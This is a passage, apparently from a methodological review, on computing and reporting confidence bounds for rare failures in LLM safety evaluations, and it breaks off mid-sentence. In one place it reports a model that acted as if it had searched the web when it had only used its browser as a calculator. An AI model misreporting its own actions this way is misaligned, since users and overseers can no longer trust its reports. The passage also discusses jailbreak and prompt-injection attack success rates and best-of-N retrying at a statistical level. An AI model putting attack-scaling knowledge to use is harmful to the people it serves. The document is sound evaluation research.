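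In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a failure rate is below a threshold by combining many automated labels with a small human-labelled sample. They describe their error control as guaranteed for finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that vanishes only as the samples grow. They warn that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds for such cases. At low failure rates, the combined test can also be less likely to approve an acceptable model than a test that uses the human labels alone. Their formula for statistical power gives this result for a threshold of 1%, a true rate of 0.5% and the same judge. This happens because the evaluator has to estimate the judge's false-alarm rate from those same human labels, and the error in that estimate is larger than the error in estimating the failure rate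 directly.

A simpler remedy is to have people check every flagged output. Few outputs from a well-defended model are flagged, so this takes little time, and the analysis then only has to account for missed failures.

### How often current judges are wrong

A grader can miss many failures and still overstate the failure rate. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compares a GPT-5 grader with human labels on 1,250 responses, each graded for four kinds of harm. People marked 146 of the 5,000 decisions as harmful. The grader missed 76 of these, a sensitivity of 48%, and wrongly flagged 233 of the other 4,854 (4.8%). It therefore flagged 6.1% of decisions, compared with 2.9% for the human labels. Of the 76 misses, 63 had an educational, fictional or similar framing. With a sensitivity of 48%, 300 trials with no flagged failures would give an upper bound of 2.1% on the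 failure rate.

Attacks can make false alarms more common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged, from four models under five kinds of attack. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset. Because people labelled only flagged outputs, the study can't show how many failures the first judge missed. One of the attacks tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and counts as successful if the judge flags any answer. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers and its errors were independent, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers.

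Misses are harder to measure, because the result depends on how researchers choose the outputs to check. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a check of its judge, GPT-4o-mini, using 100 outputs the judge had flagged and 100 it had passed. One of the flagged outputs was safe, and 13 of the passed ones were unsafe. The judge therefore caught 99 of the 112 unsafe outputs in the sample, or 88%, but that figure depends on the sample having equal numbers of flagged and passed outputs. If the judge flagged 10% of all outputs and had the same error rates within each group, it would catch only 46% of failures. The paper calls its harm rates mild underestimates, but whether they are mild depends on how many outputs the judge passes.

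A stronger judge may not catch what a weaker one misses. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial judge that decides clear cases itself and sends uncertain ones to a second model. The judge confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, so they never reached the second model. Llama-Guard-3, a separate safety classifier, missed 15 of those 30, compared with about 3 if its errors had been independent of the judge's. In a later audit, two human annotators found 10 harmful responses among the confident passes, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the 10. But the annotators agreed only weakly and did not both mark any of the 10 as harmful, so some of these misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as harm.

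Other studies found the same difficulty. In an audit for *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters could give only 132 of 240 responses a clear label, and GPT-4o matched 103 of those labels. The audit deliberately included many responses on which automated judges disagreed, so it overstates how often grading is this difficult. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports 90% agreement between two judges on 400 responses, but one judge flagged 62, the other flagged 49, and both flagged only 36 of the same responses. Overall agreement can be high because judges agree on the safe responses, even when they disagree about many of the failures.

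The cheapest judges are the least suitable for supporting a claim of zero failures. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a detector that searches for fixed phrases labelled fewer than 1% of outputs unsafe because it missed most of the unsafe ones. Missing verdicts cause a similar bias. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, one judge disproportionately refused to grade outputs that violated those rights. An evaluator who drops ungraded outputs or counts them as safe understates the failure rate.

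### Several categories of harm

Judges also identify violent content better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). A single sensitivity estimate for the whole test can therefore hide low sensitivity in one category.

Even with a perfect judge, a test that covers many types of harm gives an imprecise estimate for each one. Suppose 300 prompts cover 20 types with 15 prompts each, and none causes a failure. The 95% upper bound on the average failure rate across the types is 0.99%, but the bound for any single type is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or 18.1% (14.2% with mid-P). If the model failed on 10% of prompts of one type and never on the others, it would still pass all 300 prompts 21% of the time.

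Twenty 95% bounds are also less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If every type had a true rate just above 18.1%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one type had no failures, which would make its bound false. A team that published only the bound for the type with the fewest failures would then often publish a false one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error allowance by the number of bounds, which leaves 0.25% for each of the 20. The chance that any bound is false is then at most 5%, and the bound for a type without failures rises from 18.1% to 32.9%.

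An evaluator who needs only one ceiling for all 20 types can avoid the correction by reporting the largest of the 20 ordinary bounds. The largest bound is at least as high as the bound for the type with the highest true failure rate, and that bound falls below the true rate less than 5% of the time. If no type has any failures, the ceiling is 18.1%. One failure in one type raises the ceiling for all 20 types to 27.9%, and two failures in one type raise it to 36.3%, which is above the corrected bound for a type with no failures. The evaluator must choose between the two approaches before the test.

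Adding prompts helps much more than either approach. Bringing the upper bound for every type below 1% takes 299 prompts per type with no failures, or 5,980 in all. With the Bonferroni correction, it takes 597 per type, or 11,940 in all.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

Ray and Thakkar (2026) explain in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that an ordinary interval guarantees coverage when the number of trials is chosen in advance. The guarantee no longer holds if the results influence when the test ends.

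Suppose a team wants a Clopper-Pearson bound below 1% and checks after every prompt. It can stop after 299 prompts without a failure, after 473 with one failure or after 628 with two. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first of these points, 7.6% by the second and 9.3% by the third. If the team never stopped testing, the model would be certain to pass eventually, because random variation would push the bound below 1%.

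A team can, however, stop whenever it likes if it commits to claiming a bound only while no trial has failed. It would then falsely claim a bound below 1% only if a model with a failure rate of at least 1% passed the first 299 prompts, which happens less than 5% of the time. The run without failures must start with the first prompt. In 3,000 trials of a model with a 1% failure rate, there is about an 80% chance of a run of at least 299 passes somewhere, so a run that the team picks out afterwards is weak evidence of a low failure rate.

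### Patching, rerunning and choosing the method afterwards

Suppose 3 of 300 prompts cause failures, and the developer trains the model to refuse those three. A rerun of the same 300 prompts may well produce no failures even if the model is no safer on new ones. The first run's upper bound of 2.56% still applies if the patch has created no new failures, but the rerun can't lower it to 0.99% because it shows only that the patch works on known attacks. The developer would need to test the model on new prompts to calculate a new bound.

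A team that patches its model and retests on fresh prompts can still understate the failure rate if it repeats the cycle and publishes only the first round with no failures. If the patches had no effect, a model with a 1% failure rate would have a 22% chance of at least one clean round in five rounds of 300 prompts. A team that plans for up to five rounds can allow each a 1% chance of error instead of 5%, which raises the upper bound for a clean round from 0.99% to 1.52%.

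Evaluators can also choose prompts, judges and interval methods after seeing the results. Beyer and colleagues found that researchers often test on subsets of public prompt sets without properly documenting how they chose the subsets. A team that drops prompts after seeing the model fail on them can report zero failures on almost any test. Feng and colleagues require evaluators to choose a judge using separate data, or to correct for the number of judges they tried.

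If a team computes several upper bounds and reports the lowest, the reported bound falls below the true failure rate whenever any of them does. Its coverage at each true rate therefore equals that of the method with the lowest coverage at that rate. A team that chose the lowest of the Clopper-Pearson, mid-P and Jeffreys bounds after 300 trials with no failures would report the Jeffreys bound, whose coverage can be as low as 85.3%. If the team names its method before the test, readers know which coverage applies.

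### Bounds that allow continuous checking

A team that wants to keep testing after a failure and stop whenever it chooses needs an anytime-valid bound. Such a bound is built from a confidence sequence, which Ray and Thakkar describe as a series of intervals, one for each number of trials, with the stated probability that every interval contains the true rate. The guarantee therefore covers whichever interval the team stops at.

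Herbert Robbins published a simple version for counts in 1970. After x failures in n trials, it keeps every rate p at which

P(X = x) > α / (n + 1)

This works because the ratio 1 / ((n + 1) P(X = x)), calculated at the true rate, behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a fair game. Its expected value after the next trial always equals its current value. Such a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The rule excludes the true rate only when the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 95% level, so the chance of ever excluding the true rate is at most 5%.

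The price is a much wider interval:

| Failures in 300 trials | Upper limit, two-sided Clopper-Pearson | Upper limit, Robbins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22% | 2.86% |
| 1 | 1.84% | 3.64% |
| 3 | 2.89% | 4.92% |

The Robbins limit falls below 1% after 984 prompts without a failure, compared with 368 for the two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit. Other confidence sequences are narrower at some counts and wider at others.

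A team that needs only a few planned checks can get a tighter bound. Suppose it checks only at 300 and 600 trials, allows a 2.5% error at each, and sees no failures. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound is then 1.22% at 300 trials and 0.61% at 600, compared with a Robbins limit of 1.55% at 600.

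## How published evaluations report low failure rates

A reader needs the number of failures, the number of trials and the definition of a trial to recompute a published bound or notice that it was chosen conveniently. Several recent research papers give all three, but the system cards and overviews that AI companies publish with new models often give percentages or comparisons instead. In a preliminary review of nine such disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

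### Claude 2 and its five answers per prompt

That exception must be a 2023 result for Claude 2, because Anthropic's model card is one of the nine and gives both numbers. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and for 4 of them it gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Treating each prompt as a trial, Kaur calculates a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The mid-P interval is 0.39% to 2.92%.

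However, Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, so the judge scored 1,640 answers, while the published count is of prompts. If one flagged answer was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 answers were flagged, a rate between 0.24% and 1.22%. According to the card, the attack worked in about half of the answers in one of the four cases, which narrows the range only slightly.

Kaur considers the rate per answer the relevant one for deployment, because users receive answers. That is right for a user who asks once, but the rate per prompt better describes the risk from an attacker who can send the same prompt repeatedly. Giving both counts in the card would have covered both cases.

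### Four more studies, recomputed

Dahir's test of harmful prompts in English and Somali has the simplest design of the four. Each model was given each prompt once at temperature 0, and any response that was not a refusal counts as a failure. Two of the models refused all 100 English prompts.

*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models give better help when they receive a description of the user's current state, such as how focused they are. Human raters also checked 360 cases for safety failures and found 13. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 3 of its 90 cases, and GPT-5.6 Terra failed in none of its 90.

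*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) covers a different kind of failure, in which a dangerous prompt gets past a filter, whatever the protected model then answers. The filter uses a language model that reads each incoming prompt several times and votes each time on whether it is dangerous. A vote for "dangerous" adds two points, a vote for "safe" subtracts one, and the filter blocks the prompt if the total is positive. It was tested on 1,045 published prompts that had already broken leading models through random changes to spelling and capital letters. The filter blocked all of them, both with five votes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with 25 from the much smaller Llama-3-8B.

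Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) built *RefusalBench*, a benchmark of biology prompts. To check its calibration, they wrote 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse and sent each one five times to each of 19 models. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, refused all 75 times.

The table gives the 95% limits on the failure rate for each result, using the trials as the studies counted them:

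| Result | Trial | Failures | Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | Mid-P, one-sided | Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | Mid-P, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Prompt with five answers | 4 of 328 | 2.77% | 2.59% | 0.33–3.09% | 0.39–2.92% |
| Dahir, Gemma-2-9B in English | Prompt with one answer | 0 of 100 | 2.95% | 2.28% | 0–3.62% | 0–2.95% |
| Arroyo Gallego and colleagues, all four models | Rated case | 13 of 360 | 5.68% | 5.53% | 1.94–6.10% | 2.02–5.94% |
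| Arroyo Gallego and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 | Rated case | 3 of 90 | 8.39% | 7.76% | 0.69–9.43% | 0.85–8.80% |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Altered prompt | 0 of 1,045 | 0.29% | 0.22% | 0–0.35% | 0–0.29% |
| Weidener and colleagues, seven models | Answer | 0 of 75 | 3.92% | 3.02% | 0–4.80% | 0–3.92% |

Mid-P lowers the one-sided bound by 23% when there are no failures, by 6% to 8% when there are three or four, and by 3% when there are 13. In three of these studies, the choice of what counts as a trial affects the bound far more than the choice of interval.

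### Trials that share a prompt, a scenario or a request

The 75 refusals in the biology benchmark are five answers to each of 15 prompts. Counting prompts instead of answers raises the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound from 3.9% to 18.1%. The prompts come from eight templates. If prompts from one template always succeed or fail together, the bound is 31.2%.

Weidener and colleagues allow for repeated answers in their main regression and estimate the correlation due to the prompt at only about 0.022. This figure is a poor guide to how often one model's five answers to one prompt agree, because it pools models whose refusal rates run from below 1% to about 95%, and the differences between models are much larger than the differences between prompts. Taken at face value, it would make 75 answers almost as informative as answers to 75 separate prompts.

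Another of their results has the opposite gap to the one in the Claude 2 card. The results table shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 of 75 times, but not how many prompts produced the three failures. They could have come from one, two or three prompts, so the one-sided bound on the rate at which prompts fail at least once in five answers ranges from 27.9% for one prompt to 44.0% for three.

For the Claude models, every refusal was a block by a content filter rather than a response written by the model. The bound therefore applies to Claude accessed through Anthropic's API, and the rate may differ when the same model is accessed another way.

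The 360 rated cases in the study of user states have a similar structure, with four models, five versions of the instructions and at most 30 scenarios. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the one-sided upper bound is 3.3% if its 90 cases are independent and at least 9.5% if each scenario is one trial. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues resampled whole scenarios to get intervals for their preference scores, but they used the ordinary exact interval for safety failures. The pooled rate is also hard to apply because it averages four models with rates from 0% to 8.9%, and no user would encounter the equal mixture of models that its interval describes.

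In the filter study, all 1,045 prompts are altered versions of at most 159 harmful requests. Counting requests instead of prompts raises the one-sided upper bound on the failure rate from 0.29% to at least 1.87%. There is direct evidence that misses depend on the request. In another of the study's sets, the Claude version of the filter missed 5 of 1,000 altered prompts, and the five misses came from only three requests. If misses were unrelated to the request, that much clustering would occur about once in a thousand such tests. In a set of 1,590 altered prompts, both versions of the filter missed the same prompt, which also came from one of those three requests.

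Estimates based on a small count can also omit its interval. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the filter would make this kind of attack "500 times or so harder", which matches the two prompts in 1,000 that the Llama version missed in a set of successful attacks. Their Clopper-Pearson interval for the miss rate runs from 0.02% to 0.72%, so the factor could be anywhere from about 140 to about 4,000, even before allowing for shared requests.

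### Which methods the studies chose, and why

Armstrong and colleagues chose Clopper-Pearson because it is reliable, and accepted that it is conservative and gives slightly wider intervals than other methods. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues call their intervals "exact", and the limits match those from Clopper-Pearson. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* uses Clopper-Pearson to certify a model's behavior over whole conversations, and criticizes existing benchmarks for giving a single score without confidence bounds.

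That project fits the binomial model unusually well. Researchers link related prompts in a graph and define rules for drawing a conversation from it. The simplest rule draws prompts independently, the next follows connected paths, and the most advanced adapts to the conversation so far. Each sampled conversation is one trial, and a second model judges whether the answers are catastrophic. Because the researchers define how conversations are sampled, a reader knows exactly which failure rate the interval estimates. For DeepSeek-R1 in cybercrime scenarios, the more useful end of the interval is the lower limit, which was above 70%.

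The other two studies use the Wilson method. Dahir used it only for the two results where the bootstrap interval collapsed to a single point, and reported a refusal rate of 0.96 to 1.00 for both. Clopper-Pearson gives the same interval after rounding, since the upper limit on the non-refusal rate is 3.70% with Wilson and 3.62% with Clopper-Pearson. Dahir's other bootstrap intervals are also too narrow, but less so. Qwen-2.5-7B failed to refuse 4 of 100 English prompts, and the upper limit on its non-refusal rate is 8% with the bootstrap, 9.4% with mid-P and 9.9% with Clopper-Pearson. Using the Wilson method for every row would have fixed both problems.

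Weidener and colleagues use Wilson intervals throughout because, they argue, coverage stays close to the stated level when proportions approach 0 or 1. This is roughly right for an upper limit on failures, but they overlook the drop in two-sided coverage at very low failure rates.

None of these studies uses mid-P. They use either Clopper-Pearson or Wilson intervals, and for the clean runs in the table, the two methods' two-sided limits differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

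Rounding can hide more than the choice of method does. For the share of prompts blocked, the filter study reports the same interval, 99.65% to 100.00%, for 1,045 out of 1,045 and for 1,589 out of 1,590. A reader could not tell from the interval alone whether a prompt had got through, but the study's appendix lists the prompts that each version missed.

### What system cards give

Companies' own documents vary more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm, a test in which an agent receives harmful tasks, and an attack success rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. The results table gives no count or margin of error for either figure. A rate of 0.30 would have a Clopper-Pearson interval of 21% to 40% with 100 trials, and 27% to 33% with 1,000.

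Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* page and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* report automated safety results as an absolute percentage increase or decrease, separately from human red teaming. A fall of half a percentage point could mean that the failure rate went from 1% to 0.5%, which halves the risk, or from 10% to 9.5%. Calculating a confidence interval for the change requires the number of failures and trials for both models.

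OpenAI's summaries are comparative too. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model is "significantly safer" than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios and improves on both unsafe requests and unnecessary refusals. "Significantly" has a technical meaning in statistics, but the passage mentions no statistical test. OpenAI is more careful about results with no observed failures. In September 2026, it added to the model's system card that such results do not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to consider them together with the remaining failures, signs that the model recognizes tests, and the limits of monitoring. An upper confidence bound on the failure rate would quantify the uncertainty due to the test's size, but not these other concerns.

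Anthropic gives more numbers than the others, often with margins of error, but the summary of its card for Claude Opus 5 describes the results in words, reporting "high harmless response rates" and over-refusal among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes a test of honesty with about 4,100 simulated sessions, which a second model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behavior. Rounding the session count makes little difference, since with no failures the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound would be 0.075% for 4,000 independent sessions and 0.071% for 4,200. Readers need to know how many sessions showed each kind of behavior and how many different scenarios the sessions used.

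Evaluations should report counts rather than only a margin of error, because readers have to guess how the company calculated the margin. If the 0.15 points around Anthropic's 99.90% harmless rate for child safety are a standard 95% margin for independent trials, the only counts that fit are 2 failures in about 1,900 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.25% using the margin, but 0.38% using the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. If Anthropic adjusted the margin for related prompts or averaged several answers per prompt, the counts could be quite different.

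Repeated attacks make it even harder to tell what unit a reported rate is based on. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Claude Fable 5 card reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks that plant instructions in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If there were 40 scenarios, for example, that would be 33 successes in 8,000 attempts. All 33 could come from one badly defended scenario, or each from a different one. In either case, the 8,000 attempts are not independent trials, because the attacks are adaptive.

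Kaur's review found that none of the nine disclosures reports how strongly results from related prompts or repeated answers depend on one another.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance in the United States leaves the choice of interval open. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) calls for reporting test results with measures of uncertainty but does not prescribe how to calculate them. NIST's 2026 report on benchmark statistics goes further on one point by distinguishing between a fixed list of questions and similar questions in general.

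Several of the reports above would be better if they made that distinction. The filter study ran every prompt in a published file, so its upper limit of 0.35% matters mainly for further prompts of the same kind. The limit applies to those prompts only if the 1,045 tested are a fair sample of them, which readers can judge if the report states where its prompts came from.

### A format that lets readers recompute the interval

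Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each category of harm, including the trial unit, the exact counts, the number of answers per prompt, and upper bounds with and without an allowance for clustering. Kaur argues that laboratories already have all the information the template requires, but this is doubtful for several entries. A laboratory cannot estimate the correlation between related prompts from a run with no failures. Kaur also admits that it is hard to estimate how often an attack succeeds against a model whose risk is acceptable. A laboratory that has to leave such entries blank may be tempted to skip the whole template.

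Recomputing an interval takes much less. Dahir's paper contains every item needed, so its result for Gemma-2-9B can serve as a model. One sentence is enough:

Gemma-2-9B refused all 100 harmful English prompts, answering each once at temperature 0, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate of failing to refuse is 0% to 3.62%.

The interval is two-sided because Dahir's other intervals are, and switching to a one-sided bound after seeing zero failures would weaken the coverage guarantee. The entry for the judge should also mention any answers the judge did not grade and how well its grades matched human labels. Dahir's judge returned no classification for 34 of 800 answers, which Dahir then labelled by hand. The judge agreed with Dahir on all 74 answers in a spot check, but only six were harmful, too few to rule out a sensitivity as low as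 54%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failures, x | 0 answers that did not refuse |
| Trials, n | 100 |
| Unit | One English prompt, half from each of two public sets of harmful prompts |
| Answers per prompt | 1, at temperature 0 |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5; the author labelled answers it declined to grade |
| Sidedness and level | Two-sided, 95% |
| Method | Clopper-Pearson |

Readers can use these entries to calculate a mid-P interval of 0% to 2.95% if they prefer that method. They can also replace n with 50 if they suspect that the 100 prompts contain only 50 distinct requests, which gives a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 7.1%.

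## What a bound on the test rate says about deployment

If a test of 300 independent prompts produces no failures, an evaluator can report that the failure rate is "below 1% with 95% confidence". A rate below 1% could still mean thousands of failures once the model is in wide use. The bound also applies only to prompts from the source that the evaluator sampled, each sent once, and it holds in deployment only if the model behaves as it did in the test.

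### Thousands of failures under a 1% bound

A test of 300 trials with no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of 0.99%, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, and also with a rate of 0.001%. A million similar requests would produce about 9,900 failures at the first rate and about 10 at the second. At the mid-P upper bound, they would produce about 7,600.

These figures apply only if all million requests resemble the tested prompts. If only one in 1,000 does, the bound allows about 10 failures among those 1,000 requests and sets no limit on failures among the other 999,000.

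The expected number of failures in deployment depends on what counts as a failure, as well as on the number of requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of requests by the average failure rate, which it estimates from 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model, gave incoherent answers 6.1% of the time. Gemma gave almost none but failed to refuse much more often, at a rate of 14.1%. The ratio between the two models' expected failures therefore depends on whether incoherent answers count.

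### What a clean run is evidence against

Kaur uses the term "false certification" for a clean run by a model whose true failure rate is unacceptable. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts passes a 520-prompt test without a failure 59.4% of the time. The chance depends heavily on the true rate:

| True failure rate | Clean run of 520 prompts | Clean run of 2,100 | Clean run of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
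| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

After 520 prompts without a failure, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%. That bound is correct for a model with a true rate of 0.1%, but the result doesn't prove that the rate is below 0.1%.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one candidate rate over another. It is the probability of the result at the first rate divided by its probability at the second. For a clean run and candidate rates p₁ and p₀, it equals

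((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

After a clean run, meaning one with no failures, the odds of p₁ against p₀ equal the odds before the test times the ratio of the run's probability at p₁ to its probability at p₀. In 300 trials, the expected number of failures is 3 at a rate of 1% and 0.03 at a rate of 0.01%, so a clean run has a probability of 4.9% at the higher rate and 97.0% at the lower. The ratio is about 0.05, so the odds of the 1% rate against the 0.01% rate fall to about a twentieth of what they were. A clean run barely changes the odds of a 0.01% rate against a model that never fails, because that ratio is 0.97. Someone who thought these two equally likely before the test should still give the 0.01% rate a probability of 49%.

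Kaur compares each harmful rate with a rate half as large. A clean run of 520 prompts divides the odds of the harmful rate by 13.7 if that rate is 1%, but only by 1.03 if it is 0.01%. Kaur concludes that a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure in 520 prompts when the harmful rate is above 0.13%. This is correct but easy to misread, because a single failure also favors the lower rate when the harmful rate is above 0.27%. A clean run outweighs a single failure that favors the harmful rate only when that rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

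How low the odds of the harmful rate must be depends on how much worse it is to release a harmful model than to delay a release unnecessarily. Under Kaur's rule, if it is 100 times as bad, the odds must be no more than 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, reaching that threshold takes 915 prompts without a failure when the harmful rate is 1% and the alternative is 0.5%, and 92,097 when the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%.

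### When no affordable test is large enough

For very rare harms, Kaur argues that no affordable benchmark can provide useful evidence of safety through a clean run. The limit is approximately

p = −ln(τ) / (N(1 − r))

where N is the largest affordable number of trials, r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of the harmful one, and τ is the likelihood ratio that counts as informative. Kaur sets N to 100,000 and both r and τ to one half. The limit is then about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 prompts.

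The formula is sound, but the limit depends on those choices. Requiring the odds to fall to a tenth raises the limit to 0.0046%, while allowing a million trials lowers it to 0.00014%. A million trials is feasible for a large developer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, although collecting conversations is easier than writing a million independent attacks.

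The argument also assumes approximately independent trials and a fixed judging rule, since a stricter judge could raise the rate above the limit. Kaur adds that the result would change if someone found an adaptive method whose required effort grew more slowly than 1/p as the failure rate p fell.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate failure rates from fewer answers by focusing on inputs that are likely to cause failures. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school math problems by changing names and numbers, and found that failures were concentrated in a few versions. In one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method, importance sampling, draws failure-prone versions more often, then removes the resulting bias by weighting each failure by the version's original probability of being drawn divided by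 its new one. In the best case, it needed 1/156 as many answers as ordinary sampling for the same precision.

However, the search adjusts its sampling only when it finds failures. If the early samples contain none, it continues to draw every version equally often and doesn't reduce the number of samples needed. Importance sampling can therefore estimate the rate of a rare failure with fewer samples once it has found some examples, but it does not make a run with no failures more informative. It also requires a known probability for every prompt, which is available for a math template but not for real users' requests.

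A graded measure of severity can guide a search before it finds any failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The method finds prompts that cause fairly long answers, varies them to find longer ones, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. For example, if each step keeps the most extreme 10%, three steps reach one prompt in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but it draws its prompts from an artificial distribution over word fragments. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as reference measures, not as estimates of deployment rates.

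### From test prompts to deployment prompts

Suppose a model fails on every request in Welsh and on no others. A red team that writes only in English will never see a failure, however many prompts it sends, but if nearly all the model's users write in Welsh, nearly all their requests will fail. Kaur makes the general argument that the prompts that cause failures may have almost no probability in the test and almost all of it in deployment. Without an assumption that links test prompts to deployment prompts, zero failures in a test imply no upper limit on the deployment failure rate.

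If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment rate is at most ten times the test rate, so a bound of 0.99% becomes 9.9%. If deployment prompts are no more likely to cause failures than test prompts, the original bound also applies to deployment. This second assumption is often reasonable for ordinary users, because red teams try to write prompts that cause failures. It is less reasonable for attackers, who may know methods that the red team never tried.

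Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the sets had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to each other but only 0.06 to the queries, so the sets do not represent ordinary use. They could still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

A developer can reduce the gap between test and deployment by testing on real conversations. Williams and colleagues took the openings of recent ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the failure rate as a forecast for deployment. After release, they measured the same 20 kinds of misbehavior in real traffic. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates, but for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

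The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the measured rate was 35.2. Sampling error is not a plausible explanation, since two cases in 100,000 trials, for example, would give a two-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 7.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one.

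Even a test with realistic prompts can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Comparing two systems

A confidence interval also cannot show which of two models is safer if their tests measured different things. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make attack success rates comparable: it must make sense to compare the underlying probabilities (conceptual coherence), and each observed rate must be a valid measurement of its probability (measurement validity). The prompts must represent the attackers' intended goals, and the judge's errors must not favor one system.

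One published comparison reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The researchers generated one answer per prompt for the older attack, but for the new one they generated 392 per prompt and chose the answer that looked most harmful. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time, so the two figures do not show which attack is more effective.

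The second condition fails when a test counts acceptable answers as failures. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts includes a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that answering it would not violate any reasonable reading of the usage policies the set is based on. Adding more prompts like this would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

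### Repeated attempts

The comparison with 392 answers shows how much retrying can help an attacker. If each try has an independent chance p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the failure rate p is 0.5% per try, 100 tries produce at least one failure 39.4% of the time. The same calculation converts an upper bound on p into an upper bound on the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries. After 300 trials with no failures, that bound is 63% with Clopper-Pearson and 54% with mid-P. The two methods' bounds differ by only 0.23 percentage points for one try, but by almost 10 points for 100 tries.

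Prompts usually differ in how often they cause failures, and this matters if an attacker keeps sending the same one. The following three models all have an average failure rate of 0.5%:

| How failures are distributed | One random prompt sent 100 times | 100 random prompts sent once each |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 0.5% of the time | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| 10% of prompts fail 5% of the time, the rest never | 9.9% | 39.4% |
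| 0.5% of prompts always fail, the rest never | 0.5% | 39.4% |

The 63% bound still holds for an attacker who repeats one random prompt, but it may be much too high, because repeating a prompt that never produces a failure achieves nothing. An attacker who draws a new prompt each time has the same 0.5% chance on every try, regardless of the model. Neither column covers an attacker who finds a prompt that always works and shares it with others.

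Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of these differences in two Llama 2 models. When they raised the temperature, which makes answers more varied, the average success rate for one try stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. The success rate over 49 tries rose because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use these differences to predict the success of large attacks. They assume that the success rates of individual prompts follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and estimate both from a limited number of tries per prompt. For large N, the share of prompts that resist all N tries is then roughly proportional to N^(−α). If S(n) is the share of prompts that have succeeded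 within n tries, the prediction for N tries is

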